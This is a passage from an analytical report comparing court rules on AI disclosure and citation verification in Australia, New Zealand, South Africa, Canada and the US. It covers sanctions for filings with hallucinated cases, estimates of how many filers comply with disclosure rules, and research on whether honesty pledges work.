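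*Director of Public Prosecutions v GR* shows that general encouragement may achieve little. A defence lawyer used AI to help write submissions that contained nonexistent cases and made-up quotations. The prosecution agreed to the submissions, which did not stop the errors from reaching the Supreme Court. The court gave the lawyer a chance to correct the document, but the revised version cited legislation that did not exist. Justice Elliott said that AI output was unacceptable unless someone had "independently and thoroughly verified" it, and that litigants and practitioners had to follow the guidelines.

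The Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the state government on changing the law, considered whether to make disclosure compulsory. The Victorian Bar wanted lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they had checked the content, and the state's civil and administrative tribunal, VCAT, also leaned towards disclosure. In the regulator's census, 68% of respondents thought lawyers should have to disclose AI use in litigation. The Supreme Court, the County Court, the Coroners Court and the Magistrates' Court either opposed mandatory disclosure for submissions or saw little value in it.

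The commission agreed with the courts, for reasons also raised in England: people often don't know that a product contains AI, and a judge mainly wants to know whether the submissions are accurate. It also expected a compulsory rule to turn disclosure into a box-ticking exercise. The Judicial College of Victoria warned that too much disclosure could hide the important information.

The commission also decided against asking filers to state that they had verified AI output. Its reasons are weaker than those it gave against disclosure. It quotes the Supreme Court's opinion that certification is unnecessary and recommends teaching people about the risks. A certificate covering all citations would avoid the practical objections to disclosure. The commission was willing to ask for a verification statement on character references because their writers have not sworn to them. Submissions are also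 unsworn, and self-represented litigants who write them have no professional duties, although Victoria's civil procedure legislation gives them a duty to further the administration of justice.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission instead proposed a checklist borrowed from Singapore. People would fact-check and edit AI content and look up every reference in a reliable source, without using another AI tool to do it. The commission took a different approach to experts. Victoria already required experts in criminal trials to disclose when AI helped them generate or express an opinion, and to identify possible biases in the tool's output. The commission's *Recommendations* would extend that approach to civil trials through the code of conduct for expert witnesses.

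The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) adopted much of this in Practice Note SC Gen 25, which replaced the 2024 guidelines on May 14. It requires no upfront statement about AI. Court users should check that each authority exists and supports the legal position the document cites it for, and that each quotation is accurate. The note refers self-represented litigants to AustLII, a free database of Australian law. Court users cannot rely on one AI tool to confirm what another has written, but they may read original sources stored inside an AI product. This is a sensible allowance for lawyers whose research databases now include a chatbot.

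If asked, court users must be able to identify which portions AI produced and explain how they verified them. That will be difficult for anyone who has edited an AI draft several times. Williams and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Clayton Utz, advise keeping the prompts and outputs. Otherwise, a litigant who is asked months later may have no record to show.

The change of form gives the court more power to enforce its rules. Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users and judicial officers* notes that judges can consider a breach of a practice note when managing a case or deciding costs. Lawyers who rely on unverified output may also be referred to their regulator or have to pay costs personally. The County Court and VCAT have since issued their own practice notes, which appear on UNSW's list.

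### Queensland makes a name count as a certificate

Queensland has the closest thing in Australia to a general citation certificate. The Supreme Court of Queensland's *Accuracy of References in Submissions* (2025), a practice direction dated September 24, requires written submissions to end with the name of the person responsible for them. If that person is a lawyer, the name must be an individual's, not a firm's. By adding their name, or allowing someone else to add it, the lawyer tells the court that they have verified the "accuracy and relevance" of every reference to legislation, cases and other sources.

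The direction begins with the risks of AI, but the duty applies to every submission, as Florida's does to every filing. Lawyers can easily add their name out of habit, as they can a signature in Florida. Readers can't tell from the submission whether anyone checked the sources, so the system depends on lawyers knowing what adding their name now means.

In Queensland, a barrister who presents oral submissions must verify the references in them and also becomes responsible for the references in the written submissions, whoever drafted them. This gives the barrister a strong incentive to look up the cases. Under this rule, LoDuca, who signed Schwartz's work after reading it for style, could not have treated the research as somebody else's job.

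A lawyer whose submissions cite nonexistent material may have to show why they should not pay costs personally, and the court may refer them to the Legal Services Commissioner for investigation. The direction is less strict with self-represented litigants, who must "endeavour to ensure" that their references are accurate. Their names on submissions do not make the same representation to the court as a lawyer's name does. The direction lists four free websites where they can check references. If they rely on a fake case, they may face an adjournment and a costs order.

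Judges may become less lenient. In a case quoted by the Victorian commission, Judge Porter told a litigant in person who had filed hallucinated cases that litigants in person do not get "a free pass". He suggested that, as the public learns about hallucinations, recklessly putting AI output before a court could amount to contempt.

### The Federal Court of Australia

The Federal Court of Australia consulted for a year before issuing its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), dated April 16. In an April 2025 notice that applied until then, the court had reminded people of their existing duties and told them to disclose AI use if a judge or registrar required it.

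For pleadings and submissions, disclosure is still needed only when the court asks. But many filed documents must name the person responsible for preparing them, and if AI helped, the court expects that person to have confirmed that the authorities exist and "support the proposition stated", that the evidence cited exists and is reasonably likely to be admissible, and that chronologies are accurate. This list describes a reliable submission better than the one in New South Wales, but the responsible person does not sign a separate statement that they made these checks.

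For evidence, however, people must disclose using generative AI to summarise or analyse information on which a witness relies, or to create images, recordings and other media for the court. They must also disclose any other use that could reasonably be expected to affect whether the evidence is admissible or how the court assesses it. They must state briefly, at the start of the document, where and how they used AI.

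The practice note is narrower than Williams and colleagues suggest when they describe it as mandatory disclosure whenever AI has been used to prepare affidavits, expert reports and other evidence. A witness who has AI correct the punctuation in an affidavit probably has nothing to disclose, but one who has it summarise 3,000 emails and then swears to what they contain certainly does. The last category is vague enough that cautious lawyers will disclose more than they need to.

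The Federal Court says disclosures will protect people from being misled and help the court gather information about AI use for future reviews of the note. The second reason is unusual, since few courts have said how they will find out whether their AI rules work. The disclosures could show how experts and witnesses use AI, but not how often lawyers cite invented cases, because the duty does not cover submissions.

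### The rest of Australia

Other Australian courts have mostly chosen disclosure on request. South Australia's guidelines work that way, and Western Australia's require disclosure when the court directs it or where it is "otherwise necessary or appropriate", according to Williams and colleagues. The Supreme Court of Tasmania published guidelines in October 2026. Carolino (2026) reported in *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* that lawyers who ignore the guidelines may face proceedings before the Legal Profession Board or a personal costs order. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice Direction* on AI applies to all proceedings in both the court's divisions, including migration cases like *Valu*.

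A Sydney lawyer preparing the same witness for two courts therefore needs two affidavits. The Supreme Court affidavit must state that nobody used generative AI to write it. The Federal Court requires a disclosure at the start of the affidavit only if AI was used in one of the listed ways. So far the courts have copied one another's definitions and warnings more readily than their requirements. The Victorian commission recommended that the state's Chief Justice consider working with other chief justices on a consistent national approach.

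### New Zealand's guidelines and *Wikeley*

New Zealand's judiciary published guidelines on generative AI in December 2023, with separate versions for judges, lawyers and non-lawyers. Lawyers do not have to disclose that they used a chatbot unless the court or tribunal asks. The reasoning, which resembles the English approach, is that a lawyer who has followed the guidelines, and in particular has checked the output, has already dealt with the main risks, so disclosure would add little.

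The version for non-lawyers, meant for people representing themselves and those who help them, warns that a chatbot is no substitute for a qualified lawyer. Users are responsible for the accuracy of everything they give the court and must check a chatbot's answers. They should not enter any information that is not already public, which rules out most of what a litigant would want to ask about. They too may have to disclose their use of AI if the court asks, but they do not have to sign anything about it in advance.

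The Court of Appeal drew attention to the guidelines for non-lawyers in *Wikeley v Kea Investments* in November 2024. Kenneth Wikeley, who was representing himself, had filed a document that appeared to be AI-generated and cited cases that did not seem to exist. The court took the matter no further. The dispute was about a Kentucky judgment for more than US$100 million against Kea, an investment company. Kea said that the judgment rested on a forged agreement, and the New Zealand courts agreed that the judgment was a fraud.

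That response was mild, and probably proportionate in a case with far larger issues to decide. But it left unclear what the consequences of breaching the guidelines are. They are not rules of court, so judges who want to do more have to use their ordinary powers over costs and contempt. A litigant who reads *Wikeley* would learn that a court may notice fabricated material, but not that there would be any penalty for it.

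The guidelines do not appear to have changed in substance. An October 2025 report by the Victorian Law Reform Commission still listed New Zealand among the places that did not require disclosure by default, and no later revision seems to have added a duty to disclose or certify.

### South Africa's two judgments

South African judges have had to respond to AI use in filings without guidelines for filers. In *Mavundla v MEC: Department of Co-Operative Government and Traditional Affairs*, decided in the KwaZulu-Natal High Court in January 2025, Philani Mavundla wanted permission to appeal in a dispute with the provincial government. His lawyers' supplementary notice of appeal cited nine cases, and Judge Bezuidenhout found that only two existed.

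A trainee had found the cases, and the barrister who relied on them in court had not read them. When asked, the trainee denied using a program such as ChatGPT and said the cases came from law journals. The judge then asked ChatGPT about one of the missing cases, and it answered that the case existed. This single test illustrates why Victoria forbids using one AI tool to confirm another's output. As in *Ayinde*, a disclosure rule would have been little use against someone who denied using AI.

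The judge refused permission to appeal. She ordered the law firm to pay the costs of two extra court appearances from its own funds and sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers. She wrote that relying on AI for legal research is "irresponsible and downright unprofessional". Nobody had read the cases in this matter, but her statement, taken literally, also condemns a lawyer who uses AI to find cases and then reads each of them, which every Australian court described above would allow.

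*Northbound Processing v South African Diamond and Precious Metals Regulator* followed in Johannesburg in June 2025. Northbound had brought an urgent application to make the regulator release a refining licence. Its written argument cited cases that did not exist, and this time the lawyers admitted that the citations came from Legal Genius, an online tool whose makers advertised it as trained exclusively on South African judgments and legislation. The lawyers had been working under time pressure and had not checked its output.

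Acting Judge Smit accepted that the lawyers had not meant to mislead him but still referred their conduct to the Legal Practice Council. Northbound won its case, so only its lawyers faced consequences, whereas penalties in Oklahoma or the Tenth Circuit can cause a client to lose an appeal. The case also shows the risk of exempting specialist legal software, because a product built for lawyers may look like a database and still invent cases.

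Neither judgment created a duty to disclose AI use or certify citations, and no South African court appears to have adopted one since. The Legal Practice Council and the Office of the Chief Justice, which administers the higher courts, do not appear to have adopted one either. Individual divisions of the High Court can issue their own directives, so a lawyer should check the division's directives before filing. For now, a South African lawyer's duty to check citations rests on professional ethics and on two judgments that show the consequences of failing to check.

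### What a filer must sign

In all three countries, filers sign or put their names to most documents anyway. The table shows what the courts have added.

| Court | Legal argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Supreme Court | If AI helped: a statement in the document that citations exist, are accurate and are relevant | Witnesses: a declaration that generative AI did not generate the content. Experts: disclosure, after getting permission |
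| Supreme Court of Victoria | No AI statement; must identify AI portions and explain the checking if asked | No AI declaration for witnesses; experts in criminal trials disclose AI that helped generate or express their opinion |
| Supreme Court of Queensland | The responsible person's name; for a lawyer, this represents that they verified all references | Nothing under the direction on submissions |
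| Federal Court of Australia | No separate statement; the responsible person should have confirmed the contents if AI helped | Disclosure at the start of the document for the listed uses |
| New Zealand courts | Nothing about AI unless the court asks | Nothing about AI unless the court asks |
| South African courts | No AI statement or citation certificate found | No AI declaration found |

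## Do filers disclose AI use when a rule requires it?

Almost no filers in the Federal Court of Canada disclose AI use when required. That court offers the best test of a disclosure rule because its judges have given figures, which no other court seems to have done. Schmitz reported that by November 2024, more than ten months after the declaration rule began, the court had received one declaration in English and one in French. Justice Diner expected about 24,000 cases that year.

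Chief Justice Paul Crampton later told a podcast that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in all of 2024 had declared AI use, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*.

The two totals measure different things, and neither is the number of documents the rule covered. Diner referred to applications for judicial review. Crampton referred to filings, but immigration alone brought more than 24,000 that year, so his total looks like a count of new proceedings of every kind, not of documents. A proceeding can involve several documents that need a declaration, or may end before anyone writes an argument.

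In October 2025, days before he retired, Chief Justice Crampton said that very few lawyers had declared AI use, but he gave no number (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). The Federal Court does not appear to have published a number for 2026 either, and it did not take part in Canadian Lawyer's survey of the country's courts that spring.

### Estimating the compliance rate

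The compliance rate also depends on how many filings should have carried a declaration, which nobody knows. If 5% of the 28,000 filings contained AI-generated content, that would be 1,400 filings, and four declarations would mean a compliance rate of about 0.3%. The 5% is an assumption, so the table also shows the rate for a lower and a higher percentage.

| Assumed share of filings with AI content | Filings that needed a declaration | Compliance if three declared | Compliance if four declared |
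|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 280 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 1,400 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 5,600 | 0.05% | 0.07% |

If everyone had complied, only about one filing in 7,000 would have contained AI content. Crampton didn't believe that. He said that when speakers at legal conferences ask who is using AI, more than half the room raise their hands. But the show of hands is a poor estimate of how many filings needed a declaration, because people at these conferences may be unusually keen on AI, and a lawyer who uses it only for emails has nothing to declare.

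Shah and Levy (2026), in *Pro Se Automation*, ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, filed in US federal courts between 2019 and 2026. It flagged 3.5% of those from 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. If the same share applied in Canada, 980 of the 28,000 filings would have needed a declaration, and compliance would have been about 0.4%.

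Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used a different method and found more AI use. He looked for three features of AI-style writing in complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, and set his threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT. Among later complaints written without a court form, 13.9% looked AI-drafted after he subtracted the pre-ChatGPT rate. If AI use in Canada had been that common, compliance with the disclosure rule there would have been about 0.1%. But his sample covers only two categories of case and runs into 2025, when AI use was probably higher.

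Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the later figures unless people's own writing has become more like a chatbot's. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls detection software "a suspect research method", which is a fair warning about any single document.

A larger problem is that these are American complaints, and the Federal Court's mix of lawyers and self-represented litigants may be quite different. A detector also misses AI research that a person wrote up unaided. Diner wants filers to declare that too, so counting it would make compliance look worse. Even with the lowest assumption in the table, more than 98% of the people who should have made a declaration did not.

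Filings in other courts could provide better figures than these. A researcher with access to filings in the Northern District of Texas could search for the fixed heading that its disclosure rule requires. In Colorado, Judge Wang's order requires a certificate whether or not the filer used AI, so a researcher could count the people who filed no certificate, but could not identify those who falsely certified that they had not used AI.

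Elsewhere in Canada the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, says many litigants have ignored disclosure rules or did not realise they had used AI (reported in Mach, 2026, *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*). Her own court has no disclosure rule, so she is presumably describing what she has heard from others.

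### What the court did about it

The court first tried to reassure filers by promising not to draw adverse inferences, but six months later it had still received only two declarations. Its English explanatory video, posted on November 1, had more than 400 views within days. If Diner's and Crampton's counts are both right, the court received one or two more declarations before the end of the year.

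In June 2025, the court warned in its practice guidelines that people who do not comply may have to pay costs or explain why they are not in contempt (quoted in Reingold and Burns, *AI in Canada*, 2025).

In *Hussein v. Canada*, an immigration case, a lawyer disclosed his AI use only after four directions from the court. He had asked the court to admit new evidence and give him more time, and the court requested copies of several authorities he cited because it could not find them. He had relied on Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration lawyers, without checking its answers. The tool had invented two cases and the legal test for admitting the evidence, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025). The lawyer had described the invented cases as "mis-cited", which Associate Judge Catharine Moore considered an attempt to mislead the court.

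In her second decision, the Federal Court's *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), Moore wrote that "the real issue" was the lawyer's failure to declare the AI use. She ordered him to pay $100 personally. He had apologised and had not charged his client for the work. The money went to the government, and Moore thought the government should not profit from having ignored the court's directions.

Crampton called the order "a signal" to lawyers and said the court would not hesitate to impose larger sums, but $100 probably worried few of them. In *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer who had cited fake cases to take training and not to bill her client for the motion. Ontario's courts had no disclosure rule, yet the Federal Court's penalty was not obviously tougher.

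Justice Simon Fothergill imposed a heavier penalty in July 2025, in the Federal Court's *Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi* (2025). Munchang Choi, who represented himself, had cited a case that did not exist. He admitted using AI for drafting and early research but said he had written down the wrong citation for a real case. Fothergill did not believe him, because the real case had nothing to do with the point Choi was making. He removed Choi's motion documents from the court file and ordered him to pay $500.

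### Why filers stay silent

Crampton offered three possible explanations for the 2024 figure: people were not using AI, did not know about the rule, or were deliberately ignoring it. The American studies make the first very unlikely. People may also fail to disclose because they are unsure what counts as AI use or fear how a judge will react.

Ignorance of the rule probably explains much of the non-disclosure in the first year. A few hundred views is not many for a national court with tens of thousands of cases, and some of its litigants will appear there only once. Even the lawyer in *Hussein* did not mention the notice when he wrote to the court about costs, although Moore had just criticised him for breaching it. But ignorance can't explain Choi's conduct. A labour tribunal had told him about the notice after he filed submissions with more than 30 case references, only two of them accurate.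 An associate judge then told him to address the notice if he had used AI, and he still filed no declaration. He may not be typical, since a later ruling identified hallmarks of vexatious litigation in his conduct, according to Canadian Lawyer.

Some people do not know that they are using AI, or that their kind of use counts. The National Self-Represented Litigants Project, a Canadian support organisation, asks people who seek its resources whether they have used AI. By June 2026, 51.4% had said yes, but the project's director, Jennifer Leitch, suspects underreporting because some answers show confusion about what AI is. The respondents chose to seek help online, so the share among all self-represented litigants could be higher or lower.

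Lawyers have reason to be confused too. Seven months after Diner's video exempted legal research software, Moore penalised a lawyer for not declaring a legal research tool. A lawyer who saw the video could easily have concluded that the tool did not need to be declared.

The Federal Court received almost no declarations of any kind, which suggests that confusion was not the main problem. Confusion should affect borderline uses most, so people who had pasted in whole paragraphs from ChatGPT would still have filed a steady flow of declarations, and cautious lawyers would have filed some unnecessary ones, as in the United States.

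While the Federal Court's notice was still a draft, the Canadian Bar Association raised concerns about how a declaration would affect the scrutiny and treatment of a party's submissions, according to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure, won't use automated decision-making tools*. Macintosh Zheng argues that some litigants will stay silent unless the court promises not to hold AI use against them. The Federal Court made that promise, and most stayed silent anyway. Fear of scrutiny may still have discouraged disclosure, since no promise can stop readers from being more suspicious of a declared filing.

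Filers who don't disclose AI use also run little risk. Paquette says there is currently no way to confirm that a filer used AI, and in both *Hussein* and *Choi* a citation that nobody could find exposed the AI use. A lawyer who uses AI and checks every case has almost no chance of being caught for failing to declare it, while one who doesn't check is in trouble with or without a declaration. Declaring AI use offers either lawyer little benefit and invites closer reading of the filing.

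The most likely explanation is that ignorance kept disclosures low in 2024, and that low risk and fear of scrutiny have mattered more since. The evidence is too thin to say how much each cause contributed. Crampton reported little change four months after the penalty in *Hussein*, but that is a short time for news of a $100 order to spread.

A court could learn more by adding a compulsory yes-or-no question about AI use to its electronic filing system. Everyone who filed that way would see the question, so if hardly anyone answered yes, ignorance of the rule could not plausibly explain it.

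### What a declaration does for the reader

The argument for disclosure is that it alerts people who can check the filing. Crampton said that an opponent who knows about AI use may examine each citation instead of assuming that a case exists "and says what it says". Diner made the same point about judges and their law clerks. Readers with limited time would then focus on the riskiest filings.

With so few declarations, checking the declared filings can't have much effect. Even if all four declarations in 2024 had led to a perfect check, about 1,396 other AI-assisted filings would have gone undeclared, assuming 5% of filings contain AI content. A missing declaration is also almost no evidence that a filing is free of AI content. On the same assumption, a judge should put the chance of AI content at 5% before looking for a declaration and at 4.99% after finding none.

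The few filers who declare AI use may also need checking less than those who don't. They have presumably read the notice and its advice on verification, so they are probably more careful than someone who has never heard of it. This is a guess, because four declarations a year are too few to study. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers check declared filings more thoroughly.

*Hussein* casts doubt on the idea that opponents will do most of the checking. The government's lawyers did not respond to any of the court's four directions about the missing cases. Moore wrote that if they had noticed the fake cases, they should have told the court. Those directions were a much stronger warning than an AI disclosure in the first paragraph of a filing. The lawyers may have checked and said nothing, or they may have been too busy to check because the court's immigration caseload had multiplied.

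Lloyd's Register was a more active opponent. It knew that Choi had filed AI-generated cases at the labour tribunal, told the court about them, and asked for his documents to be removed. So knowing about AI use can help when the opponent has a reason to act on it. But Lloyd's Register knew that Choi had already cited fake cases, which is far more useful than knowing that a litigant used a chatbot.

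Even if more filers complied, their declarations might not single out the risky filings, which is also the problem with blanket declarations. Some judges already have to check widely without any declarations. Paquette says that once judges can't take references at face value, every authority in a filing may need to be checked. Justice Steven Hinkley of the Alberta Court of Justice told Mach that reading submissions, especially from self-represented litigants, used to be one job and "Now it's two." A judge who looks up every citation gains little from learning which filers used AI.

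## Do signed certificates change how carefully people check?

No study seems to have compared how carefully people check court filings with and without a certificate. The evidence comes from individual cases and from experiments on honesty outside the courts. In the clearest cases where a court already required a certificate, the filers who cited fake material had not signed one. The requirement failed to get the people who most needed to check their filings to sign, but that doesn't show that signing is useless.

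### The boilerplate argument and the reply

In *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026), Ryan Walter argues that certificates add nothing practical to Rule 11. He reasons that someone who signs a filing under that rule without opening the cases will sign a certificate just as carelessly, so the certificate becomes standard text that people sign unread. Walter would rather make filers submit a copy of every case they cite.

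Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge in New York, told Law360 Pulse that even before AI, lawyers often cited cases to her that did not support their arguments. The Rule 11 certification had not made those lawyers read the cases carefully.

Paykin (2026), in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, makes a similar case against a New York bill that would require a separate affidavit with every AI-assisted filing. Lawyers' signatures in the state's courts already certify that their papers are not frivolous, and judges have punished fake citations under existing rules. Since June 1, 2026, a statewide rule, Part 161, has also required lawyers who use AI to make sure their papers contain no fabricated authorities. It does not require them to disclose the AI use, although individual judges can add requirements.

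The reply to the boilerplate argument is that people can make the Rule 11 certification without knowing it exists. A separate statement shows them the duty on the day they file, in words a self-represented litigant can understand. Someone who has signed a statement that every case exists also can't later claim not to have known about the duty to check. Justice Frederick Myers of Ontario's Superior Court described his province's certificate in these terms, writing that the rule-makers hoped it would teach lawyers to check and "not to trust factums generated by AI or by others", according to extracts from his ruling published by Sookman (2025).

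Each argument may be right about different people. A reminder can help someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases, or who knows but is in a hurry, but it won't help someone who already knows the cases are fake. In August 2026 the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered a self-represented man to pay his ex-wife $1,000 for citing four decisions that did not exist. A lawyer had told him they were fake before he filed, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026).

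### Filers who left the certificate out

*Ko v. Li* was an early test of Ontario's certificate. Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer with a 30-year career, filed a factum dated April 25, 2025, asking the court to set aside a divorce order and remove an estate trustee. *AI Hallucinations Lawyers* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces Justice Myers' first ruling, which describes four suspect authorities. Three did not exist. The fourth was a real case, but Lee's factum said the judge had removed a trustee when he had refused to remove the trustees.

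The factum included links to CanLII. One produced an error message, and two led to unrelated cases, one about commercial property and the other about a dismissed employee. Links are weaker proof that a person found the case than they appear, because a chatbot can make up a web address as easily as a citation. But the links did help Myers discover the problem, because they didn't take him to the right cases.

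Lee's factum did not include the certificate. Myers wrote that by omitting it, counsel "may have sidestepped the process designed specifically to avoid the issue". The factum still reached Myers, and Lee relied on two of the fake cases in oral argument.

She seems to have been the kind of person a reminder is meant for. Law Times' *'Out of character'* reports that she later told the Law Society of Ontario, the lawyers' regulator, that she had been short of time and had not known about hallucinations until Myers questioned her. If she had been made to write out the certificate, she might have looked up at least one case. But she might also have pasted it in without thinking, and because she trusted ChatGPT, she could even have believed it was true when she signed it.

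The consequences she later faced had more to do with lying than with the certificate. Myers ordered her to show why he should not hold her in contempt, then dropped the matter on mild terms in May 2025 after she apologised. She had told him that her staff had used ChatGPT, but she was a sole practitioner with no associate or law student at the time and had written the factum herself. Thiele (2026), in *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*, counts three false explanations she gave the court in about two weeks.

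After the lawyer admitted this, Myers referred the contempt case to Ontario's attorney general. Criminal contempt carries up to five years in prison, according to Law360 Canada's *From hallucination to indictment*. In July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay $10,000. The tribunal was more troubled by her lies than by her failure to check, so the suspension is a poor guide to what an honest lawyer would face for the same factum. The contempt case was still pending that month, and a hearing was due later in the year.

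Myers faced the problem again in *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), the Ontario Superior Court of Justice case with the invented quotations from real authorities. The lawyer, Khalid Parvaiz, had filed his reply factum about six months after the publicity over *Ko*. Parvaiz said he had been careless, but Myers did not understand that explanation and could not see how misreading a case could produce a false quotation seven times.

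Myers suggested, but did not find as fact, that counsel might have checked that each case was real without looking for the quotations. If so, Parvaiz did the checking that the certificate then called for, and the factum was still unreliable. People may check what a certificate lists and pay less attention to everything else, which is a reason to list quotations and holdings as well as the existence of the case.

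Judge Broderick's rule in Manhattan, which requires AI users to disclose and certify, was less than a month old when he first had to remind someone about it. On November 26, 2025, in *Peak v. Maraj-Petty*, he pointed a self-represented plaintiff to the rule after finding two invented quotations in a letter. He suspected the plaintiff of using AI throughout the case. A week later, in *Bonsignore v. New York Department of Taxation and Finance*, he told the parties about the rule and asked them to declare which of their filings since it took effect had involved AI. He warned that he would strike any AI-assisted filing without the certificate, according to Ropes & Gray.

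In *Ng v. Amguard*, on December 29, the court warned a party against submitting fake citations and noted that Broderick's rule applies whether or not someone has a lawyer, as Yeary reports. None of the three rulings imposed a penalty under the rule. The parties learned what they had to do from a judge's order in the case, though they were supposed to learn it earlier from the certificate. People see a requirement on a judge's web page only if they open the page, and few self-represented litigants are likely to. To reach them, a court would have to put the statement on a form or a screen they can't avoid.

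Lawyers also have little reason to include a certificate if there is no penalty for leaving it out. Paykin points out that under the New York bill, a lawyer who knowingly signs a false affidavit risks prosecution for perjury, while one who omits the affidavit does not. The bill contains no other penalty, so a lawyer who hadn't checked a filing would be safer omitting the affidavit.

These cases can't show how often the certificate works, because no judge will write about a fake case that a lawyer looked up and deleted after reading the certificate. Nobody seems to have published the share of ordinary Ontario factums that carry the certificate, which would help in interpreting these cases. If 90% do, and signing had nothing to do with fake citations, the chance that two bad factums would both lack it is 1%. If half do, the chance is 25%. Two cases are also very few, and judges may be more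 likely to mention a certificate when it is missing.

### Signatures on unchecked work

Clear examples of someone signing an AI certificate and then filing invented cases are hard to find. Perhaps people who sign do check, but it is at least as likely that people careless enough to file fake cases also overlook the certificate requirement. The best available evidence comes from how people treat similar statements.

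In January 2026 a New York appeals court decided *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, in which a lawyer admitted using AI but said he had checked his papers. The New York State Bar Association's *New York State Law Digest* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the filings "demonstrate otherwise". Five of them contained at least 23 fabricated cases. Because he made the statement after the trouble started, when he had a strong motive to make it, the case is weak evidence about how certificates affect checking.

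*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, is better evidence for the boilerplate argument. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months with 15 fake cases and eight invented quotations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* adds that the court also found a false word-count certification in their papers. A word processor gives a word count in seconds, so if lawyers get it wrong in a signed certification, they are unlikely to be more accurate when certifying something that takes hours to verify.

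An ordinary signature most predictably fails to ensure careful checking when the signer did not write the document. Lawyers from out of state often work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court who signs or files the papers. Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations* describes a Mississippi case in which the judge found that two local lawyers broke Rule 11 by signing, though they had no part in creating the fake citations. In *Mata*, LoDuca similarly signed papers that Schwartz had written.

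Courts do not always sanction lawyers who sign filings with AI-generated errors. In a Delaware case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The leniency was humane, but it won't persuade other local counsel to insist on more time to check a brief.

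Better forms may help. Judge Broderick provides a sample form, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Certificate Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which has three boxes. The filer can tick that they personally reviewed the filing for accuracy, that someone they supervise did, or that nobody did, which is a violation according to the form. Few people will tick the third box, but including it means that a filer who hasn't checked must either admit it or tick something false. The form also has blank lines for the steps taken to verify authorities and facts, which Judge Cronan's certificate also requires. These probably matter more than the boxes, since a filer could tick the first box after reading only for style.

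### Disclosing AI use without checking

*Perez v. Evans* shows that disclosure without checking can leave errors in a filing. The plaintiff, who represented himself, noted 17 times in one document that he was using ChatGPT, but the document still contained invented cases and quotations. Judge Broderick called such errors "a tremendous waste" of everyone's time but imposed no sanction, partly because the plaintiff had admitted using ChatGPT.

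The ruling came in September 2025, a month before Broderick's certification rule took effect, so the plaintiff did not yet have to certify that he had checked anything. He may have thought that labelling the AI material was enough and that readers were now responsible for finding the errors. Leniency towards people who disclose makes sense if a court wants honest declarations, but if a label reliably reduces the penalty, people can use it to protect themselves when they file unchecked work. A court that wants disclosure should therefore also ask for a statement about checking, and base any leniency on that statement.

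### Experiments on honesty pledges

Psychologists once seemed to have strong evidence that signing at the top of a form makes people more honest. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) had people solve number puzzles and report their earnings on a mock tax form. Of those who signed an honesty statement at the top, 37% overstated their results, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who signed nothing. A field experiment with a car insurer appeared to find the same effect in customers' mileage reports.

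The original researchers and two colleagues found no effect of signing first in six further experiments, including a large repeat of the tax-form study (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

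Judges who make parties sign at the start of a case, as Starr and Olvera did, therefore can't rely on this research. The original result wouldn't have supported the more common certificate at the end of a document either, since people who signed at the bottom cheated at least as much as those who signed nothing.

Later studies tested whether pledges help at all, wherever people sign them. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths with about 21,500 people in Britain and the United States (*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, 2025). Participants played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income. Ten of the oaths improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, while the other 11 had no clear effect, so the wording matters.

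Results from real filings are less encouraging. In *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues (2017) added honesty declarations and other messages to a pop-up window that Guatemalan taxpayers saw just before filing online. More than 600,000 taxpayers took part, and none of the messages changed the average amount of tax they declared. This study is probably closer to court filing, because people were filing real documents and could click through the window without thinking.

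Participants in all these experiments knew the truth and only had to decide whether to report it, whereas a lawyer who trusts a chatbot doesn't know whether the cases exist and has to spend an hour or two finding out. The pledge research therefore helps predict whether people will lie about having checked, but provides little evidence about whether they will check. For someone like Jisuh Lee, a certificate that lists the steps would work mainly as an instruction, and these studies did not test that effect.

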